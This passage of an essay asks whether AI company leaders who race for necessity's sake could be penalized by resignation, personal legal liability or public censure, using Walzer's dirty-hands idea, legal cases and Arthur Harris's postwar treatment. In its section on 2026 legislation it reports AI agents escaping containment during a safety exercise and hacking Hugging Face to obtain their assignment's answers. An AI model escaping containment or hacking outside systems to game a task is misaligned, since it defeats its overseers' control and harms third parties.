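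But "better us than them" is about what would happen if the company fell behind its rivals, which is different from what would happen if it changed chief executives. If a successor would follow the same policy, the leader can resign without undoing what he did, because the company keeps its place in the race and the public keeps whatever safety that brings. If no successor could, the case for racing depends on one person being indispensable, a much more surprising claim for which he needs separate evidence.

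Walzer's candidate wondered whether "the political campaign or his own candidacy" made the ward boss's deal tempting. An AI leader could likewise ask himself whether he wants AI to go well or wants to be the person who makes it go well.

Perhaps the most likely case is that a successor would be a little worse. The leader's resignation would then harm the public somewhat, and somebody would have to decide whether the penalty was worth that harm. The leader is badly placed to decide this himself, since few chief executives think their deputies would do the job better.

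Boards tend to offer reassurance when a leader leaves. OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023 and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said the board expected a "seamless transition". When Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, on 12 November 2026, Nvidia said it expected its operations and product plans to continue "without interruption". Both men returned within two weeks.

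OpenAI's directors had not expected the removal to destabilise the company, according to OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Altman's account of the episode, in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, thanks employees for standing firm and Microsoft for being ready to take them all in if he could not return. Nvidia's shares fell by 12 to 14 per cent when the market opened after Huang's exit, though they were down only about 4 per cent by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). President Trump dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. "We have to protect our geniuses", a White House spokesperson told Fortune, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Incompetent or pragmatic?*

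All this is good evidence that employees, investors and a president thought these men were hard to replace, but it does little to show that AI would be more dangerous under someone else, because investors who sell shares are mostly worried about profits. Altman wrote on his return that his leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me." By August 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, was running it from day to day while Altman remained chief executive, according to *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026). Altman would now find it hard to argue that OpenAI could not manage without him.

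A leader who really is indispensable may have made himself so. Huang had as many as sixty people reporting directly to him, and Kahn quotes the governance expert Linda Ford as saying that Nvidia's board had failed to develop a succession plan. Coady expects a leader who pleads necessity to work to remove that necessity, and an AI leader can do some of this inside his own company by training a successor who shares his caution. If he has had years to train one and hasn't, his indispensability is partly his own fault.

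If the successor carries on as before, the company may only have sacrificed one man to protect its reputation, and his resignation doesn't make the race any safer. But Walzer didn't expect his ruler's penalty to undo the torture either. The successor takes on the wrong along with the job, so in time he would owe a penalty too. Losing a chief executive every few years would be inconvenient for a company, but many countries change presidents that often.

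### Leaders who came back

Altman's removal fits Duff's definition of punishment better than Carrington's resignation does. The board had the authority to dismiss him, and it publicly censured him as "not consistently candid" with its members. But the penalty lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI decided on 21 November to rehire him, and he formally returned on the 29th (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*). Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, was on the new board (Fox Business, *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO, establishes new board*). Walzer expected people who punish a ruler to suffer for it themselves, but he almost certainly did not mean that they would lose their positions while the ruler regained his.

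Altman's message announcing his return thanked many people and admitted no fault. WilmerHale later found that the board had acted within its powers in firing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the board had not fired him over concerns about safety or the pace of development. His firing was therefore not a punishment for racing, and would not have been one even if he had never returned.

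Huang also resigned for a reason unrelated to racing: he had admitted an affair that raised questions about national security. On 17 November Nvidia's chair said that Huang had broken the company's code of conduct and had no future there. Six days later, with its investigation still under way, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him after what Nvidia described as input from senior levels of the US government. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Peter Cohan, who teaches management and thought Huang had now seen that "he can do anything he wants". The episode is relevant to AI leaders only because it shows how easily a company can reverse a resignation.

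Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that Nvidia's directors had done their duty, because shareholders had gained from Huang's return. If he is right, nobody should rely on an ordinary board to keep a profitable leader out, since its duty to shareholders is a reason to bring him back. A board with a different duty may not keep him out either. OpenAI's board in 2023 governed a non-profit whose mission was to benefit humanity, yet within four days of firing Sam Altman it agreed to reinstate him.

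A leader who means his resignation as a penalty should therefore make it hard for himself to return. He could say how long he will stay away and let someone who gains nothing from his return hold him to it. He would also have to stay away from every frontier AI company, because a leader can leave one to start another, as Amodei did. Amodei wasn't doing penance, so he broke no promise, but a penitent leader who did the same would add a competitor to the race he had just apologised for.

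### When should he go?

Camus's assassins accept death after they have killed, and nobody expects them to give themselves up first. By the same reasoning, an AI leader could finish the race and accept punishment afterwards. But unlike an assassination, the AI race has no agreed end. A leader who promises to resign when it ends will decide for himself when that is, and there will always be another model to release first. By the time he resigns, it may no longer be a punishment, because he was about to retire or because an AI could do his job.

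If he leaves at once, he can't keep putting it off, but the company has no time to prepare, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a sudden departure can be chaotic. A fixed date a year or two ahead seems better than leaving at once or promising to leave when the race ends. He would have time to train a successor, and the public would know when to complain if he was still there. He must not be able to move the date on his own, or he could keep putting off his departure, as he could with a promise to leave when the race ends.

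It may seem irresponsible for a chief executive to resign while there is damage to repair. Nick's stumbling pedestrian had to stay and help, and a chief executive can help the people he has endangered in ways a private citizen can't, such as by spending more on safety, slowing a release or opening the company's records. This objection is strong in an emergency. If one of the company's systems is out of control and he understands it better than anyone, he should stay until it is contained.

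In ordinary times the objection is much weaker, since a successor can also spend money on safety. The former leader can still testify, compensate people and explain what he knew. Carrington promised the government his "active support" from outside it. A leader who says he must stay to repair the damage should be able to say what he will repair and by when, because otherwise he can use that excuse indefinitely.

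### What he takes with him

Unlike a foreign secretary, the chief executive of an AI company usually leaves with a large number of shares. If his successor goes on racing and the company prospers, he grows richer from the conduct he resigned over, without having to do any more of the work. His departure might then be closer to a reward than a penalty. If the shares carry enough votes, he may also keep much of his power.

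A leader who resigns may also gain some glory. MercoPress called Carrington's resignation the best-remembered act of his long career. The glory matters less than the money, since Walzer would honour the ruler as well as punish him. But a leader who expects admiration for resigning should not count it as part of what he has suffered.

An unconditional resignation does poorly on the five tests of a real penalty, but a leader could improve it a good deal.

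| Test | A simple resignation | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| It has a definite size and an end | Fails, because he might return next week or never | A stated number of years away from all frontier AI companies |
| Someone else fixes it | Fails, because he chooses the time and the terms | An independent body that sets both |
| It costs him some of what the act won | Passes in part, because he loses the office but may keep his wealth and influence | Giving up shares and votes as well |
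| It names the wrong and the people he wronged | Usually fails, because he need not give any reason | A public statement of what he did and to whom |
| It does not deny that the act may have been right | Passes, because he can leave and still defend the policy | Nothing more |

A leader could make most of these improvements himself, but he can't create an independent body with the authority to set his penalty. If he picked its members, people would have reason to doubt its independence.

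## Could personal legal liability serve as the penalty?

A court can decide what a chief executive did, set a penalty and enforce it, whether or not he is sorry. He can't give himself that authority, even if he is. Walzer's ruler had no court to try him, but the head of a company can be brought before both criminal and civil courts. Legal liability still may not provide the punishment Walzer wants, because criminal courts mostly acquit people who were right to do what they did, and civil courts that make such people pay don't usually blame them.

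### Necessity as a defence

Many states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962, for their criminal laws. Under Section 3.02, the "choice of evils" defense, someone who breaks a law because he believes he must do so to avoid some harm is justified if that harm is greater than the one the law aims to prevent. A man who burns a farmer's field to stop a wildfire from reaching a town is therefore innocent. Walzer might prefer that the court convict him and give him a light sentence, but the Code's rule matches Nielsen's view that a person who chooses the lesser evil is not guilty of anything.

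An AI leader might not need this defence. He doesn't intend to hurt anyone, so prosecutors would probably accuse him of recklessness, which the Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If racing really made everyone safer, the risk was justifiable and he wasn't reckless.

The defendant's own opinion of which evil is greater doesn't decide whether the defence succeeds, and he can't use it at all if the legislature has plainly ruled it out. A chief executive who broke a law against racing would be asking a jury to reopen a choice that legislators had already made. A defendant also loses part of his protection if he carelessly created the emergency or carelessly judged that he had to act. If the man who burned the field had started the wildfire by neglecting a campfire, a court could convict him of a crime that requires only recklessness or negligence, but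 not of one that requires intent. Cullity similarly distinguishes predicaments that are a person's own fault from those that aren't.

This limit could apply to a leader who founded an AI company out of ambition, or who never checked whether his rivals were as careless as he said, but it would not apply to the kind of leader Walzer was writing about, who had good reasons at every step.

English judges came closer to what Walzer demands in the case of Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed a sick cabin boy in 1884 and ate him to survive. The judges refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder and sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. The sailors received a definite punishment, and the law made no exception to the rule against murder. However, the judges thought the men should have starved rather than kill the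 boy, and a leader who believes that racing was right could not honestly agree with a verdict like that.

### The ship at the dock

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has a better match. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth during a violent storm. No tug would come for it, so the crew kept it tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship repeatedly against the dock, causing $500 in damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that casting off would have been foolish but still made the ship's owner pay. Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam*, Vermont's highest court had decided that a dock owner may not push away a boat sheltering from a storm. Under the two decisions, a shipowner may use someone else's dock in a storm but must pay for the damage his ship does.

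The Minnesota judges held the shipowner liable because the crew had deliberately kept the ship at the dock, saving it at the dock owner's expense. If the storm had thrown the ship onto the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. The judges compared him to a starving man who takes food without moral guilt but should still pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented, arguing that the crew had been careful and that anyone who rents out a dock accepts the risk of storms. An AI leader could hardly use this argument, since most of the people he endangers never went into business with him.

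This rule comes closer than any other in law to making people pay for a choice that was right. The payment resembles the compensation that Levy recommends, except that it comes from the person who benefited instead of society as a whole. The rule also answers the objection that paying would imply the leader should have acted differently, because nobody in the case thought the crew should have put out to sea.

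Paying for the damage is still not a punishment. The judges didn't condemn anyone, so the $500 was compensation, and in Feinberg's terms not even a penalty. The owner presumably also thought it a bargain, since the ship was worth far more than the damage. If the ropes had held the ship steady and the dock had survived, he would have owed nothing. By the same rule, an AI leader whose gamble succeeded would owe nothing to the people he had put at risk. Liability also fell on the owner, although it was his captain who decided to stay at the dock.

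### When the executive himself must answer

Companies usually pay for what their employees do, as the shipping company did, and a company can't go to prison. Executives are personally liable for wrongs they commit or direct, but in a large organisation it is often hard to show who directed what.

American food and drug law avoids this problem with the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the president of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated medicines, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. In 1975 it upheld the conviction of John Park, who ran a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, over a rat infestation in one of the chain's warehouses. Park said he had relied on his subordinates. The court held that an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent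 the violation and failed to, unless he was powerless to do so. Park was fined only $250, but executives have occasionally received harsher sentences. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives to three months in jail over a salmonella outbreak, although investigators had found nobody at the company who knew that the eggs were contaminated.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes closest in criminal law to what Walzer wanted, because it lets a court convict an executive in public without claiming that he was a bad man. The usual objection is that if courts can convict people who were not at fault, a conviction is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, and the public may stop treating it as a condemnation. The doctrine also applies only when a law has been broken, and no food and drug law covers the training of AI models.

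Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, corporate law has required directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, to make an honest effort to set up a way of learning about serious risks, and not to ignore the warnings they receive through it. In 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty to officers such as chief executives. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win with. Even when shareholders win, the executive pays damages to the company. The duty exists to protect the company, so a leader who endangered the world without costing his shareholders money might not have breached it.

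Britain's rules for senior bankers seem better suited to the purpose. Since 2016 a bank has had to tell its regulators which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. If something goes wrong there, the regulators can fine or ban that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter of complaint. A similar rule for AI would at least settle in advance who is responsible for a decision to train or release a model. But a leader who raced for good reasons and took every precaution he could would have a strong argument that he had taken reasonable steps.

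### Who pays in the end?

Even an executive who loses in court may not lose any money. Delaware law gives companies broad power to indemnify their executives, which means paying their legal costs and damages. When an outsider sues, the company can pay for the executive's lawyers and any settlement or judgment, provided he acted in good faith and reasonably believed that he was serving the company's interests or at least not opposing them. It can even pay a criminal fine if he meets those conditions and had no reasonable cause to think his conduct was unlawful. It cannot pay damages he owes to the company itself, but an insurer can, under a policy the company buys.

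Personal legal liability fits Walzer's demand rather poorly. A leader has dirty hands, and is not just a criminal, because he acted in good faith for the sake of something important. The same good faith entitles him to have his company cover what he owes, so the more sincere he was, the less he is likely to pay.

Personal payments are rare in practice. "Outside Director Liability" (2006), by the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found thirteen cases in about twenty-five years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. Outside directors are those who don't also work for the company. Chief executives are more exposed because they make more of the decisions, but they benefit from the same protection.

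Lawmakers can change this. British financial regulators forbid banks to pay their managers' fines or insure against them, so Staley had to pay his own fine. A prison sentence doesn't need such a rule, because an insurer can't serve it on an executive's behalf.

### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." But the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a computer without being told to. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that when an agent does something that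 would be criminal if a person did it, nobody may be liable under existing law.

Over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such attacks. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then add, "But we're not responsible for it". This is a caricature, but Walzer would have recognised the complaint, because a leader who admits the danger but refuses to answer for it does only half of what he asks.

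The next day Hawley and a Democrat, Chris Murphy, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said, according to the same report, that executives whose products cause damage could even go to jail. Prosecutors would ordinarily have to prove an executive's own part in the offence first, unless the law adopted something like the rule in Park's case. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position is at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

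Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a more drastic bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Anyone who attempted to violate or get round the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty". When Sanders announced the bill in early September, Axios reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

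This bill comes closest to making racing itself a crime, but it would not punish anyone for past racing, since the American Constitution forbids Congress to punish acts that were legal when committed. It would also do little to express Walzer's mixed verdict on a leader who raced after the ban. A court would convict him for making the wrong choice, because Congress would have decided that nobody may build these systems, whatever their rivals do. But most leaders would presumably obey, and the bill would remove much of their reason for racing by stopping their American rivals too.

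In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (Reynolds, 2026) lists heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's activity in the state. These penalties would apply to companies. The legislature won't consider the proposal before March 2027 unless it holds a special session. Uthmeier is also criminally investigating how the man accused of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University used ChatGPT.

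Existing state laws don't make the leader pay personally either. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put their main duties on large AI developers. The New York law can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of even the smallest covered company's annual revenue.

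Lawmakers also disagree about whether a careful company should have to pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls this a core dispute and adds that a model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that deployed the model and the user may all share responsibility. If liability depends on reasonable care, a company whose leader raced for good reasons and took sensible precautions is not liable. Under strict liability, the company must pay even then, as the shipowner did. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would impose strict liability and, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. At the Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths connected to AI cyberattacks.

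Strict liability can compensate the people who get hurt, but it doesn't condemn the person responsible. Criminal law generally condemns people only for unjustified acts. Walzer wants the leader to be penalized and told that what he did was wrong, even though he was right to do it, and neither branch of law was designed to do that.

### Leaders as defendants

A few plaintiffs have sued AI executives by name. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that OpenAI brought forward the release of GPT-4o to beat Google, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death and blamed misuse of ChatGPT. Several other families have since named Altman in similar suits.

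The Raines accuse Altman of a kind of racing, but even if everything they allege is true, this isn't a case of dirty hands, because releasing a product ahead of Google doesn't save anyone from a catastrophe. The case is useful mainly because it shows that a complaint against a leader needs a particular decision, a date and someone who suffered. A person who can say only that the race has put her in danger, along with everybody else, would find it very hard to sue.

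Megan Garcia also named individuals when she sued over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Her defendants included the company's two founders. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle without disclosing the terms. A settlement can give a family money and spare them a trial, but the public learns very little from it about what anyone did wrong. By contrast, the chatbot subscribers who sued over the AI leaders' agreement to slow down sued the companies.

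### Would it make leaders more careful?

Giorgos Tsetis, who cofounded a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, argues for personal liability in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He calls corporate fines "just another line item" and says AI leaders can make billions from decisions while risking nothing themselves. He says that being responsible for products people swallowed kept him awake at night, and that this was good for the business. His own exposure made him worry about what wasn't on the safety checklist, want to hear bad news early, and be more willing to slow down when there was money to be made.

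This is one man's favorable account of himself, but some better evidence supports it. In "For Richer, for Poorer" (2021), the economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws had begun to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change, so two bankers in the same town could have different amounts to lose depending on when they married. Banks run by men with the new protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and propped up more bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

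A comparison by Michal Barzuza and David Smith (2014) supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Nevada shields directors and officers from liability more than other states do, and companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 per cent more likely to have to correct their published accounts. Part of the difference arises because companies with something to hide choose Nevada. The bankers' wedding dates are better evidence, since few men postponed their weddings to make riskier loans. But a nineteenth-century banker who lent too much endangered his own depositors, and unlike an AI executive who races out of necessity, he had no reason to think that his caution would help a worse competitor gain control of the world.

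Tsetis wants consequences only for executives who know that their systems pose serious risks and release them anyway, who underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. His other conditions are sensible, but the first describes nearly every leader who says he races out of necessity. Amodei, for example, has published long essays about the danger. If knowing about a risk makes a leader liable, prosecutors will find it easiest to convict the ones who warned the public, and future leaders will learn to write less down. Liability for hiding a danger avoids this problem and seems much easier to defend.

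The most serious objection to personal liability comes from the claim of necessity. If the law threatens the heads of AI companies with prison or ruin, those who worry about doing harm are the most likely to leave. Those who stay may be bolder, richer, or surer that nothing will go wrong. The careful leader says he races to keep such people from leading, but the penalty would make it easier for them to take over. Rivals abroad would also be beyond the reach of American courts.

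This is a drawback, but liability also applies to the careful leader's domestic rivals. When one company slows down alone, the others can pass it. When every chief executive in the country faces the same penalty, they all have a reason to slow down, which is what the careful leader says he has been asking for. It would be odd for him to object to a law that also frightened his rivals, though he could fairly object to one that reached only him or only people who had been candid.

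*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives: giving companies immunity from suits if they accept measures such as outside audits, and a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was responsible. A no-fault scheme might well serve injured people better than years of litigation, but nobody would have to say what the leader did to them. Immunity would free the leader from the one court he might otherwise have had to face.

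### Thirteen trillion yen

Japanese courts have tried personal liability on a very large scale. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had estimated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, based on an earthquake assessment that a government body published in 2002. TEPCO's managers asked for further study instead of starting to build defences.

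Shareholders sued on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen, then more than $90 billion, for the cost of decommissioning the plant, compensating residents and cleaning up the land. An executive who earned 100 million yen a year and handed over all of it would need about 133,000 years to pay this. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the order. It held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size from the 2002 assessment, which was not reliable enough. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court. In March 2025 that court had upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges of negligence. A third, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024.

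The executives did not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense, since nobody thought it was necessary to leave the plant unprotected. Their case still bears on what a court could do to an AI leader after a disaster, provided courts still existed. The first judges based the damages on the harm, which is normal in civil law and sensible for a small accident, such as a ship damaging a dock. After a nuclear accident, it produced a debt that no person could pay. Although the amount is definite, someone who owes 13 trillion yen is in much the same position as someone who owes ten times as much, because neither can ever finish paying, whereas Walzer's ruler was supposed to have some hope of being clean again.

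The money would also have gone to TEPCO, although the people who had lost their homes had a better claim to it. It took thirteen years for two courts to read the same assessment and reach opposite conclusions about how a sensible executive should have read it. An AI leader could less easily claim he had no warning, because he may have written one himself. But he would probably have warned of danger in general, and his lawyers would argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular accident.

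### How liability does on the five tests

A civil judgment and a criminal conviction fail different tests.

| Test | Damages in a civil suit | Criminal conviction |
|---|---|---|
| It has a definite size and an end | Passes if the harm is modest, but after a disaster he could never finish paying | Passes, because a sentence has a length |
| Someone else fixes it | Passes if a court decides, but only in part if he negotiates a settlement | Passes |
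| It costs him some of what the act won | Usually fails, because his company or its insurer pays | Passes if he goes to prison, but he may get a fine back |
| It names the wrong and the people he wronged | Passes after a judgment, but usually fails after a settlement | Passes for those he harmed, but seldom for those he only put at risk |
| It does not deny that the act may have been right | Passes under strict liability, but fails if the plaintiff must prove carelessness | Usually fails, because a court that thought he was justified would acquit him |

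Strict liability would score best if the leader's own share were capped and he could not be indemnified or insured for it. A court would decide the case in public, and he could still believe he had been right. The cap would have to be high enough to hurt a very rich man, and the company would still owe the victims the rest. The main weakness is that he would pay nothing unless somebody got hurt, so a leader who risked everyone's lives without causing harm would keep everything he gained.

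### Fighting the charge

Executives seldom stand trial without complaint, as Walzer's protester does. They hire good lawyers, contest the facts, the law and the court's jurisdiction, and often settle without admitting anything. A leader who spends five years and several million dollars fighting a penalty has arguably not accepted punishment.

But someone can defend himself in court and still submit to its judgment. Socrates argued at his trial that he was innocent, and even suggested that Athens reward him with free meals. After the jury condemned him, his friends offered to help him escape, but he refused because he thought he should obey the verdict. An AI leader could likewise deny accusations he believes to be false. A court can make mistakes, and confessing to something he hadn't done would not help the public.

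His conduct outside the courtroom is probably a better guide. He can defend himself as hard as he likes and still claim to accept the penalty if he hands over the records, tells the truth about what he knew and pays the judgment himself. But if he lobbies for immunity, hides documents or moves his money out of the plaintiffs' reach, he is trying to stop any court from holding him to account.

The executive may not be free to admit fault. Liability insurance commonly forbids the insured to do so without the insurer's consent. An admission could also expose his company to further suits, so its lawyers will tell him to say as little as possible. He can give up his own insurance, but he can't give away his shareholders' money just to ease his conscience, so he may have to resign before he can speak freely.

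The plea of necessity is a further problem, because a defendant who raises it is asking for an acquittal. If he succeeds, he has shown that he was right, and he receives no penalty. A leader who took Walzer seriously would have to plead guilty, which most lawyers would advise against. He would then explain why he thought he had to do it, and ask the judge to consider the explanation only when deciding the sentence.

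## Could public censure be punishment enough?

The public can censure an AI leader without a trial, so no judge has to convict someone who was right to race. Denying power and glory to the greatest liars, as Walzer suggests, is a penalty of this kind. The public can't easily take power from the head of a company, but it can deny him glory by withholding admiration. A government can leave him off its honours list, a university can decline to give him an honorary degree, and journalists can stop calling him a visionary.

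### The dishonouring of Arthur Harris

Sir Arthur Harris led the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command from February 1942 until the end of the Second World War and concentrated on bombing German cities. English Heritage's *Sir Arthur Harris (1892–1984)* puts casualties at 45,000 in Hamburg in 1943 and 25,000 in Dresden in 1945. His treatment after the war is Walzer's fullest example of a penalty for dirty hands.

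Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, rules out legal punishment for leaders who kill innocent people in a supreme emergency. He wants some other way of blaming them, but finds it "radically unclear" what that would be. He thought the British government had found one. It gave other well-known commanders peerages, with seats in the House of Lords, but not Arthur Harris, who had led Bomber Command. A plaque in Westminster Abbey listed the dead pilots of Fighter Command, who had defended Britain, but the bomber crews had none, although far more of them had died. Harris took the omission as an insult and left for Rhodesia.

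Walzer admits that this isn't really a case of dirty hands, because the bombing was simply a crime once the danger of a German victory had passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the end of what Walzer calls the "supreme emergency" to about the end of 1941, before Harris took command. Walzer uses the example anyway because Britain's leaders seem to have believed they faced a dilemma.

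No British leader had admitted that the bombing was wrong. Without such an admission, Walzer claimed only that refusing to honour Harris went "some small distance" towards restoring respect for the rules of war. He also thought it cruel for a nation to use unscrupulous men when it is desperate and disown them afterwards. He would have preferred Churchill to tell the country what moral wrongs it had committed to survive. Churchill could have praised the airmen's courage while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they had done.

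### A penalty that nobody explained

When a government withholds an honour without giving a reason, people have to guess what it means. In a February 1946 comment reprinted in The Spectator (1996), the writer pointed out that people more senior than Harris had decided on the bombing, and asked why Portal, Tedder and Dowding had all received honours when Harris had not. If a well-informed Englishman couldn't tell what the penalty was for, it can't have done much to confirm that the bombing was wrong.

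Harris may not even have been refused anything. The International Churchill Society (2015) repeats a story that he turned down a peerage because his crews had not received their own campaign medal. Any dishonour was also mild, since he received plenty of other honours. In Hansard's *Sir Arthur Harris*, a defence minister asked about recognising him listed a high order of knighthood in 1945, promotion to the RAF's highest rank in 1946 and a baronetcy, a hereditary title below a peerage, in 1953.

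Walzer also seems to have been wrong to blame Churchill for withholding the peerage. Churchill lost the election of July 1945, and the historian Martin Gilbert (2008) writes that the decision fell to the new prime minister, Clement Attlee. Churchill wrote to Attlee in January 1946 to protest, but Attlee would not change his mind. Attlee was hardly impartial, since as Churchill's deputy he had chaired the committee that approved the raid on Dresden.

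### The wrong man

Harris thought he was a scapegoat, and Peter Lee, in *Return from the Wilderness*, largely agrees. Lee holds that responsibility grows with authority, so Churchill bore the most, followed by Charles Portal (the head of the RAF), Harris, and then the crews. The order that made German civilian morale the main target went out on 14 February 1942, nine days before Harris took up his post. In a memorandum in March 1945, after Dresden, Churchill questioned bombing cities "for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". He withdrew the memorandum after Harris objected furiously, but Lee reads it as an attempt to shift responsibility for something Churchill himself had demanded.

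Walzer agrees that Churchill deserved a full share of the blame. He doesn't think it matters much that Churchill escaped it, because historians can always criticise him later, though that would not have consoled Harris.

Lee adds that Harris made himself easy to blame. He never apologised and never hid what he had done, while his superiors fell silent. Censure may often fall on whoever is most open about an act instead of whoever is most responsible for it. An AI leader's position is closer to Churchill's than to Harris's, since he decides his company's policy. But his company could let a head of research take the blame for a bad release, and the public could censure the one chief executive who talks frankly about the danger while his rivals advertise.

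The crews had the least say and arguably suffered the most from the government's silence. Of about 125,000 aircrew, 55,573 died. According to the RAF Museum's *Bomber Command clasp*, the government never awarded the Bomber Command medal proposed after the war. In 2013, veterans finally received a clasp, a small bar worn on the ribbon of another medal. The museum holds one awarded to Flight Lieutenant Frederick Hendry, who had died in 1999.

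### Honour restored

Other people can undo public censure later. Westminster Abbey's *Sir Arthur Harris* records that his name went up in the Abbey's RAF chapel in 1989 with those of other wartime leaders, so the building Walzer cited as evidence of the snub now honours him. In 1992 the Queen Mother unveiled a statue of him outside the RAF's church in London. Its inscription calls him a great commander and says the nation owes him and his crews "an immense debt". UPI's *Peace activists protest monument to 'Bomber' Harris* (1992) reported a crowd of more than two thousand, at least ten arrests, and memorial services in several German cities that day. In October somebody sprayed the statue with red paint and the word "Shame".

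Members and supporters of the Bomber Command Association, not the government, paid for the statue. They raised about £100,000, so a fairly small group of loyal veterans could reverse the state's verdict. The head of an AI company could do this far more easily. A government that refuses him a medal still can't stop him from paying for a hospital named after him.

A larger memorial to the bomber crews opened in London in 2012, with an inscription that also commemorates the people of all nations who died in the bombing (*Queen unveils memorial to Bomber Command airmen*, 2012). This is nearer to what Walzer wanted from Churchill, since it honours the airmen and acknowledges the people killed, although it includes no admission that anyone wronged them. The memorial did not settle the argument, and by January 2019 vandals had attacked it four times (Houghton, 2020, *The last battle*).

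AI leaders may well be among the lucky few whom Walzer expected to escape censure because their achievements make people forget what they did. If AI cures several cancers, few people will ask whether the leaders honored for it had any right to take the risk.

### A boy's life or a million dollars

Whether the public censures an AI leader probably depends on what it thinks he was choosing between. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested a similar idea in a study published in 2000. They gave 228 people a story about Robert, who managed a hospital's resources. In one version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend it on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the hospital's only liver. The researchers call the first choice a taboo trade-off, because it weighs something sacred against money,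 and the second a tragic trade-off, because it weighs one sacred thing against another.

They also varied whether Robert decided easily or after long thought, and whether he saved Johnny. Participants rated how bad, foolish, immoral, unfair and disgusting his decision was, and the researchers combined the answers into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7. Participants also said whether Robert should lose his job, whether he deserved punishment, and whether they would end a friendship with him.

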